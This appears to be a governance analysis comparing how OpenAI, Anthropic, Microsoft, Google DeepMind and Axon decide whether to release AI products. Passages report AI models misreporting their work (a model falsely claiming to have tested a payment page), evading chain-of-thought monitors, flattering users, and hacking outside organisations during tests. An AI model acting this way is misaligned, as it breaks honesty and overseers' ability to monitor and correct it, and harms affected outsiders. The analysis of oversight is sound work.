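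If OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or his delegate made the final decision, perhaps after advice from SAG. The directors' committee could also have intervened or signaled that it would. It's just as possible that the safety staff reported bad results and the executives immediately agreed with the staff. Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier that month, so he may have needed little persuading.

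### Was either model a compliant release?

The GPT-4o update almost certainly complied with the Preparedness Framework. A chatbot's flattery has no obvious connection to any of the three tracked categories, and OpenAI had just stopped tracking persuasion, probably the closest category it had ever tracked. OpenAI tests "potentially frontier models" for severe dangers. It didn't say whether it ran those tests on this update, but they would not have revealed the problem. If SAG had reviewed the update and disliked it, the framework would have given the group no reason to call the safeguards insufficient.

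The update did conflict with another company document, the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reviewer who wanted to stop the update could have relied on that text without appealing to her own ethical views. However, she would have had trouble proving the breach because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Whether the update complied with "company policy" therefore depends on which policy is meant.

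GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The models released before and after it both reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it very probably did too. For such a model, the framework requires safeguards against its own misalignment as well as against malicious users. OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included training the model to respect safety restrictions, and monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. If safeguards rely partly on a model's own restraint, they are weaker for a model with less restraint. SAG could have found GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards insufficient, in which case refusing the release would have been ordinary compliance review.

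The dishonesty could also have weakened the monitoring. OpenAI had found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This finding came mainly from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, a model that might evade a monitor is harder to supervise if it also misreports its own actions.

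However, Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment, which is broader than the disasters the framework covers. A false claim to have tested a payment page may lose a shop its customers, but it won't cause a disaster such as thousands of deaths. Jain also compared the model with its predecessor, whereas the test under the framework is how much risk of severe harm remains. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope and still much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. In that case SAG might reasonably have found the safeguards sufficient.

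OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, is another possible basis for the refusal, but the launch rule of May 2025 fits Jain's explanation best. The rule lists deception and reliability among the problems that can block a launch and doesn't require anyone to show that thousands of lives are at risk. If that rule counts as company policy, OpenAI refused GPT-6.1 Astra under its policy. If only the Preparedness Framework counts, the refusal may well have gone beyond what policy required.

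OpenAI changed its rules between the two decisions. In April 2025, anyone who wanted to block a launch because the model behaved badly had to ask the company to go beyond its usual grounds for blocking one. By September 2026, OpenAI had listed bad behaviour as one of those grounds, but it did so only after the GPT-4o update had reached the public. Reviewers who found an unlisted problem would still have to ask for an exception, as the GPT-4o testers had to.

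### How the decisions compare

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in favour | Good test results; users in the trial liked it | Better writing; more persistence; better at long tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers' impressions | Worse results in alignment tests |
| When OpenAI acted | Three days after the rollout began | Days or weeks before the planned release |
| What caution would cost | Delay to a routine update | Delay to a flagship model |
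| Publicly named decision-maker | None | None |
| Met the Preparedness Framework? | Almost certainly | Unclear |

OpenAI treated behaviour more seriously in the second case. In 2025 its deception tests mostly tracked progress, while in 2026 bad results on deception helped stop the release of a flagship model. But GPT-6.1 Astra had bad metrics, so the decision did not test the most demanding part of the 2025 promise, which was to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. We still don't know what OpenAI would do if a model passed its alignment tests but a few experienced testers felt that something was wrong with it.

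The timing of a refusal mattered more for Astra than it would have for GPT-4o. OpenAI could return ChatGPT's users to an older GPT-4o in about a day, though it could not take back advice that people had already followed. A model that acts through outside tools can delete files or send emails, and restoring the previous version would not undo either. Refusing such a model before release is therefore more important, though the company has only test results to go on at that stage.

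OpenAI could have delayed the 2025 update for another week to find out what was bothering the testers, with little commercial harm. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not planned to announce it. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably did more commercial harm. OpenAI has often used its developer conference to present new products, and the refusal came one day before that year's event, while the company was competing with Anthropic for business customers.

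Even so, that cost was smaller than it may appear. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI could reuse the underlying model. Customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for the next Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. Releasing it would also have been commercially risky after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so an executive who cared only about revenue might have held it back too.

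In 2025 the testers could object, but someone else weighed their objection against the trial results. Under the powers OpenAI had announced in September 2024, the directors' committee could have delayed the update over a safety concern, but only if it had heard of one. Staff were unlikely to tell part-time directors about an update they considered too minor to announce. In 2026 the safety staff had measurements to support their case, and the company acted on them. It is unclear whether the safety staff could have blocked a launch that an executive wanted. If Altman already agreed with them, the refusal is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have stopped him from releasing the model.

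## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the decisions taken outside it

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive makes release decisions jointly with a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer therefore has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. The board of directors and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

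Since February 2026 the policy has set few fixed conditions for a release. It mainly requires Anthropic to argue in writing that the benefits of its models justify the risks. The two decision-makers are therefore unlikely to find a release unacceptable if it complies with the policy. Other people at Anthropic could still find such a release unacceptable, but they have much less power to stop it.

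### Who decides and who hears about it

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then read the draft and these criticisms. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough, and about any model development or release plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit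 Trust.

The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, however, if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. For example, Anthropic might accept that a new model would help a poisoner, but argue that he could get the same help from a rival's model. Either the board or the Trust could refuse, and the policy doesn't limit their reasons. But the policy makes the officer responsible for judgement calls about interpretation, so the officer, one of the two people who want to go ahead, may decide whether the argument is important enough to need this approval.

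| | Usual Risk Report | Report relying heavily on marginal risk | Change to the policy | May refuse a compliant release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approves | Approves | Proposes | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves | Approves | Proposes | Probably, if both must agree |
| Board | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Approves | Not under the policy, but it has general authority over the company |
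| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Gives its views | No |

The officer's entry is uncertain because the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions. If that approval is required, the officer has a veto over the chief executive. But the policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't limit who can appoint or dismiss them, so the officer may be as easy to replace as OpenAI's advisers.

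The board and the Trust also approve reports, not individual releases, and Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but neither body has to approve the analysis. It's unclear whether Anthropic would need their approval before relying on marginal risk to release a model between reports.

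Outside reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public but cannot stop it. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for their comments before the board and the Trust look at the report. The current policy also retains the yearly outside check of procedure.

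### The Trust's power over the board

Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Their main power is over the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors, while Anthropic's founders effectively control the other three seats. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) adds that one of the Trust's seats has extra approval requirements, and that a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the models.

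The Trust could therefore try to stop a release through the directors it chose, who can presumably overrule or replace the chief executive. This would be slow if the launch were only a week away, and the directors don't have to vote as the trustees want. The trustees can also object publicly, since they write the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, let them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

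According to NPR, the Trust can be abolished with the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore prevent this by disagreeing. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Each founder owns shares worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that threatened the share price would give them a motive to do so.

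Outside shareholders would have trouble defending it in court, because they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and keep that share throughout the case. Sharma thinks investors should also ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust.

### From fixed conditions to written arguments

Earlier versions of the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that a model needed once it had certain dangerous abilities. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 14 May 2025, the company could proceed with a model if it either showed that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards or put the next set, ASL-3, in place. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

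These conditions could be strict about small details. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It thought the extra days had improved the tests, and later extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic relied increasingly on opinion to decide whether its models had reached the important thresholds. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

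Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the pledge and most of the fixed lists with Risk Reports. The policy now lists four dangers in a table: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Some firm promises remain, including one to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. These protections include filters on what people ask Claude and what it answers.

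A Risk Report is largely an argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to assess the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have an undetected severe flaw that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic must also explain in each report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

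For the chief executive and the officer, reviewing whether a release complies with the policy is therefore now nearly the same as judging whether it is acceptable. If they think its risks outweigh its benefits, they can refuse it through the ordinary procedure.

Anthropic employees who object to a launch are worse off than they were under version 2.2 of the policy. An engineer who thought a launch was unsafe might then have been able to point to a required safeguard that was missing. Now she may have to persuade the chief executive that one of the eight claims is too optimistic. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, but a weak argument isn't obviously a violation. Anthropic could follow the whole procedure and still release a model that it believed posed "significant risks in absolute terms".

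Anthropic is free to be more careful than the policy requires. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, made this clearer by stating that Anthropic may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. Anthropic could therefore refuse a compliant release without contradicting the policy. But the policy leaves this choice to the company as a whole and doesn't give the board or the Trust a separate right to make it.

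### Did Anthropic weaken its commitment?

On paper, it did. Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and it now promises to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
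- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

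This is a good reason not to promise a pause regardless of what rivals do. But Anthropic could have kept its pledge and added an exception for a race of that kind. Instead, it promises to pause only under certain conditions, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, leaves open whether the change will do good overall. GovAI thinks the new reports increase transparency, although they largely rely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it also thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

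Even a pledge that management regrets can be useful to a review board, though, because directors can hold management to it. Under the current policy, the board must approve any changes, in consultation with the Trust. Directors could therefore refuse to drop a strict condition, even though the policy gives them no vote on most releases.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it had established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. This may have been ordinary compliance with the policy. Since version 2.0, the policy had required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. For example, if a model gave much better advice on growing a pathogen than its predecessor but still made serious mistakes, staff might be unable to show either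 that it had crossed the threshold or that it was safely below it. The policy would then require ASL-3. The safeguards on Opus 4 went beyond the policy only if Anthropic could have made the positive case for that model.

The chief executive and the officer very probably made the decision, since Anthropic describes its current governance rules as similar to the earlier ones. The Trust couldn't yet request an outside review. But directors who wanted the safeguards would have had a strong argument, because they could have asked management to show that the model was far enough from the threshold and treated a failure to do so as a breach of policy.

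Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 requirements in version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required its security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that would-be makers of biological weapons were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a reliable way around the model's filters, than through theft. This may well be right, but the company changed the requirement shortly before relying on it.

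### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. According to NPR, Anthropic had found in tests that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards against high-risk cyber, biological and chemical uses, but kept Mythos Preview restricted.

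Hacking is not among the four dangers in the policy's table, and Anthropic's list of changes since version 3.0 does not mention removing a cyber threshold. Directors who wanted the restriction therefore couldn't have pointed to a fixed cyber limit that Mythos had passed. But the policy's list of threats is a minimum, and the policy also requires an assessment of overall risk. Directors could have argued on that basis that a tool capable of breaking into many hospitals and power stations at once posed a catastrophic risk, though management would still have had to agree.

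NPR attributes the restriction to the company and doesn't say who made the decision. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped them delay the release, at a time when "they felt they were leading the pack". Gadinis is an outside observer, so his account is an interpretation rather than evidence of what the trustees did. If he is right, the Trust supported a restriction that the founders already wanted.

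The Trust had no power under the policy to impose that restriction on unwilling founders. It might have had a veto if management had wanted a general release and justified it by pointing to rivals' models. But a company that thought it was ahead would have struggled to argue that its rivals' models were just as dangerous.

### The pauses of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

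The decision here was about how Anthropic tested and trained its models, not whether to release one. The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but it doesn't require a pause after an incident like this and left that decision to management.

Anthropic must promptly tell its board about any confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk. But a model that attacks outsiders during a test doesn't necessarily put Anthropic in breach, and the policy gives the directors no power to order a pause when they learn of a breach. They would have had to use their general authority over the company to order one. The Trust could have asked for an outside review of the next Risk Report, but that review would have come too late to stop any tests.

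### The research threshold and the training delay

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to progress twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, with automation plausibly causing much of the speedup. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

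Even this numerical threshold left room for disagreement. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July to make clear that AI progress as a whole has to speed up, so AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not be enough.

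Anthropic based its November finding on what it expected from future models. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release, to have met the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. The compulsory outside review applies only to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could accept that its research had reached the danger point and still conclude that it had no model that required the review. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop". The officer again decides how to interpret the wording.

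Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster.

Later in November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first major stage of training, for its next frontier model until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before starting, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

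In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent safety measures as voluntary and writes that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is broader than the policy's commitments to delay, but he made it in an essay, and the policy gives neither the board nor the Trust a way to enforce it.

Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators stop a company from releasing a model commercially, or from training and using it internally, if they judged the risks unacceptable. Anthropic's policy does not give its board or the Trust such a general power.

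## Ethics review alongside safety frameworks at Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft and Google DeepMind each run two kinds of review. One covers whether a product or model meets written requirements, and the other covers wider ethical questions, such as whether a police force should have the product at all. Concerns outside the safety framework can therefore reach people whose job is to consider them. Both companies say these people help decide whether a release goes ahead, but there is little public evidence that they have stopped one that executives wanted.

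### Microsoft's written requirements

Microsoft's main rulebook for AI is the Responsible AI Standard. The company wrote the first version in 2019 to turn its general principles into instructions for engineers, and published a second in 2022. The standard covers far more than catastrophic risk. For example, a team must show that its system solves the problem it is meant to solve.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Some requirements now apply to every AI product, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a product can act on a user's behalf or hold emotional conversations. Microsoft has also aligned the new Standard with its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework for its most powerful models.

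Before releasing a generative AI product, a team submits its plans to experts, who check them against these rules. Staff submitted nearly 2,500 cases for this review between July 2025 and June 2026. The team first answers a few factual questions about the product, and an automated system then directs them to the requirements that apply.

### The Sensitive Uses process

Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review. Staff must refer a product if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

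- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides which patients get care first might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras that recognise people at a protest might.

According to Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a colleague trained in the company's AI policies then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that runs the process, and looks for similar past cases. If there are none, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of the Aether Committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts. The committee can take the hardest cases to Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team, which makes the final decision. The structure may have changed since the training page was written, because Microsoft's *2025 Responsible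 AI Transparency Report* (2025) mentions a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists instead.

Reviewers often impose conditions, which Microsoft says "often go beyond" the Standard's general requirements. For example, Smart Impression drafts the summary of a radiologist's report and could include a finding the radiologist never made. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed until the radiologist had approved them.

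Another review covered Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. The team worried that it might imitate a real person's voice, a danger similar to that of the hypothetical ransom caller. They added a check that blocks any output too different from the available voices.

Reviewers can impose binding requirements on product teams. The 2022 Standard required teams to follow "any additional requirements" that came out of a Sensitive Uses review (Microsoft, 2022). A team that ignored one would therefore breach the Standard, even if no general rule had required it before.

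The reviewers' power to refuse a project is less clear. A Microsoft witness told Canadian MPs that the review considers "whether we can move forward", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But according to the training page, some teams "were advised to not proceed", and senior executives make the hardest decisions. The reviewers seem able to stop ordinary projects but only to advise on very important ones.

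Microsoft received more than 450 Sensitive Uses submissions in the year to June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved agents or similar products, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. These figures cover what staff submitted, so they don't show how often reviewers refused.

### The California police request

In April 2019 Microsoft president Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down a request from a California law enforcement agency. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reports that the agency wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Officers would have run a scan "anytime they pulled anyone over", according to a quotation in GeekWire.

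Microsoft was concerned about mistakes, which such software makes more often with women and people from minorities. Suppose it wrongly matches one in 1,000 innocent drivers from one group and one in 100 from another. If police stop 1,000 innocent drivers from each group, they will wrongly suspect about one person from the first group and ten from the second, even though the software could be right at least 99% of the time.

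Microsoft's training page seems to describe the same case, although it doesn't name the agency or the state. In that account, the agency asked for face scans at traffic stops, faster check-in at prisons, and identity checks as prisoners moved around inside. The working group decided on each request separately. It rejected the scans at traffic stops as "premature" because neither the technology nor its safeguards could prevent serious harm when the software made a mistake.

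Microsoft allowed a trial for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. Smith also said Microsoft had accepted a sale to an American prison because the setting was limited, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). He said the company had refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free".

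This is a good example of an acceptability judgement, since the reviewers asked who would use the software and what would happen to people when it failed. It is weaker evidence of a veto. According to the training page, the customer decided to drop the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns. Neither account mentions anyone at Microsoft who still wanted the sale. Smith presented the refusal as part of the company's commitment to human rights, so the reviewers may have been telling senior management what it already thought.

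Microsoft later made rules about this kind of sale. In June 2020 Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The rules for its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, now go further. According to Biometric Update, they forbid police anywhere in the world to use the service for live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. A reviewer who received the California request for that service today could refuse it just by citing the rule.

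### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft shared another review board, the Deployment Safety Board, with OpenAI. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had set up the board's process in 2021. A model that reached a capability threshold they had agreed on had to go to the board before its first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies prepared the evidence. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

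Microsoft's paper gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that went through the joint process. But in June 2024, *The New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version on Bing users in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it.

Microsoft at first denied it, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. After the article appeared, it changed its account and said that some tests had mixed Bing's results with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It acknowledged that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

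In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. He also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

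It isn't clear why the test went ahead. Engineers may have considered a small trial research rather than a release, even though it involved real Bing customers. Or someone may have known about the board and decided not to wait. Either way, the test began before the board had made a decision, so nobody had to override one. A veto is of little use if staff can start a trial without asking, and later approval can't protect people who have already taken part.

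### Google DeepMind's framework and its two councils

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The September 2025 version sets capability thresholds for help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and speeding up AI research. It also deals with models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. A governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release.

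Google DeepMind has two councils that might do this. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies extreme risks from very capable future systems and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council has a wider job. It reviews research, products and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's general ethical commitments. A voice model that could help callers fake a kidnapping should concern this council, though it probably would not concern the AGI Safety Council.

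The February 2025 version of the framework listed both councils and a Google-wide compliance council as bodies that could approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold. A council can hold back a model by rejecting that response as inadequate, but this is a refusal under the policy and doesn't establish that the council could reject a compliant release.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council can probably reject a release that complies with company policy. According to Google's 2025 model cards, the short documents it publishes about its models, the council made release decisions on some Gemini models after reviewing ethics assessments and test results. A body that makes release decisions can presumably reject a release. But Google publishes model cards for models it releases, so the decisions they record are approvals. Google also doesn't explain in its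 public descriptions of the council who could override it.

Under the framework, the risk of a compliant release is acceptable, so a council that rejected such a release would have to base its decision on the AI Principles.

### The change to Google's AI Principles

Google wrote the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

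In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. In the new version, the company commits to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

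Suppose an army asks for software that helps drones choose targets. Before the change, a reviewer could object that this was a weapon and that Google didn't make weapons. Now she has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, or that the software would conflict with international law, and a manager may reply that it would help a democracy defend itself and kill fewer civilians than the alternatives.

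The council can still refuse, but it will find a refusal harder to defend to managers who want the contract. The new approach has some merit, since a flat ban can also block projects that most people would accept on reflection. The old list also left room for argument about a product's main purpose. Still, Google now relies on judgement where it once had a rule, the reverse of what Microsoft did on police cameras.

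### What two reviews gain and what they risk

The main benefit of adding ethics review to a safety framework is that it covers a wider range of products. Reviewers who ask about injury, rights and life opportunities can consider a police camera or a radiology tool, even though neither has much to do with safety-framework risks such as biological weapons.

Ethics reviewers can also deal with products that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. In 2025 Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme to write early guidance on new abilities, such as agents that operate a computer for the user. That guidance may later become part of the Standard, so reviewers can also help write the rules.

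Each group may assume that the other has dealt with a problem. Suppose a chatbot offers friendship to lonely people. Compliance staff confirm that it responds properly to messages about suicide, but leave the ethics reviewers to decide whether teenagers should use it. The ethics reviewers see good test results and assume that someone has tested it with teenagers. Both groups approve the chatbot, although nobody has checked how it affects a 14-year-old who talks to it for five hours a day.

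Google DeepMind's overlapping councils could make this mistake more likely, unless someone decides in each case which council is responsible. Microsoft's joint board and its later product review could have had the same problem, though there is no evidence that this caused the India test.

Ethics reviewers also depend on other people to send them cases. At Microsoft, an employee has to notice that a product might injure someone or restrict their rights. These broad triggers should catch most serious cases, but a salesperson about to close a deal has a reason not to look closely.

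## Boards outside the company: Axon and Meta

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each created a board of outsiders to question its decisions. Neither board reviews frontier AI releases, but their disputes with the companies are public, so readers can see what happened when management disliked a verdict. Axon's board could only advise, and the company ignored its advice within three weeks. Meta's board can make binding decisions, but only on individual posts and similar small matters.

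### The question Axon put to its board

The Axon AI Ethics Board wrote in its first report that Axon had set it up in 2018 to advise on AI products for police, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon sometimes took its advice. For example, the company agreed not to put face matching on its body cameras, according to the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that helped run the board.

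In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer while the officers stayed back. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon’s Project ION*, describe the year of deliberation that followed. They are former board members and Policing Project staff, so they give one side's account.

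The board narrowed the question to a pilot in which police would use the drones only where going near someone would endanger an officer. Members thought this was the most persuasive use. They then wrote the safeguards they would want:

- A human would make every decision to fire, and the Taser would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing was within the rules.
- Lawmakers would have to authorise the drones before a police force could use them.
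- An independent auditor would check any AI that helped to aim the weapon for racial and other bias.
- Axon would be able to disable the drones of a force that misused them.

Finally, in May 2022, they voted eight to four against Axon running the pilot, even if it adopted all the safeguards in their design.

The board had therefore rejected a proposal that met every requirement its own members had written. The majority objected mainly because the safeguards depended on the police. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and many don't enforce the rules they already have. Axon could vet an agency but not every officer the agency later hired. One study found that, in an average year, almost 1,100 officers working for police agencies in Florida had previously been fired by an agency.

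The four members in the minority thought the safeguards reduced the dangers enough to justify a pilot, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. Some of the majority's worries, such as sales to badly run agencies, were about what might happen after the pilot. Axon could have run the pilot and asked the board again before selling more widely, although a successful pilot would have made it harder for the board to refuse.

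### The announcement and the resignations

On 2 June 2022, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Axon announced that it had begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's executives talked about keeping the drones in school ceilings and guiding them with the schools' cameras. The board had never assessed this use and had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

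The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, as saying he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected to the new plan and to Axon's failure to consult them about it. Most of the board had voted against the pilot, but one of the nine, Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for it, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Axon had promised to consult the board, but when it broke that promise, the members could do little except object and resign.

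Axon paused the project within days. PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* quotes Smith as saying the public discussion had given the company "a deeper appreciation" of the issues. The former members attribute the pause to their resignations. On either account, the board's vote alone had not stopped Axon.

### What became of the drone and the board

Axon remained interested in Taser drones after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was again promoting the idea, though the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were a long way off. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Two months later a spokesman told The Markup that Axon had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the concept.

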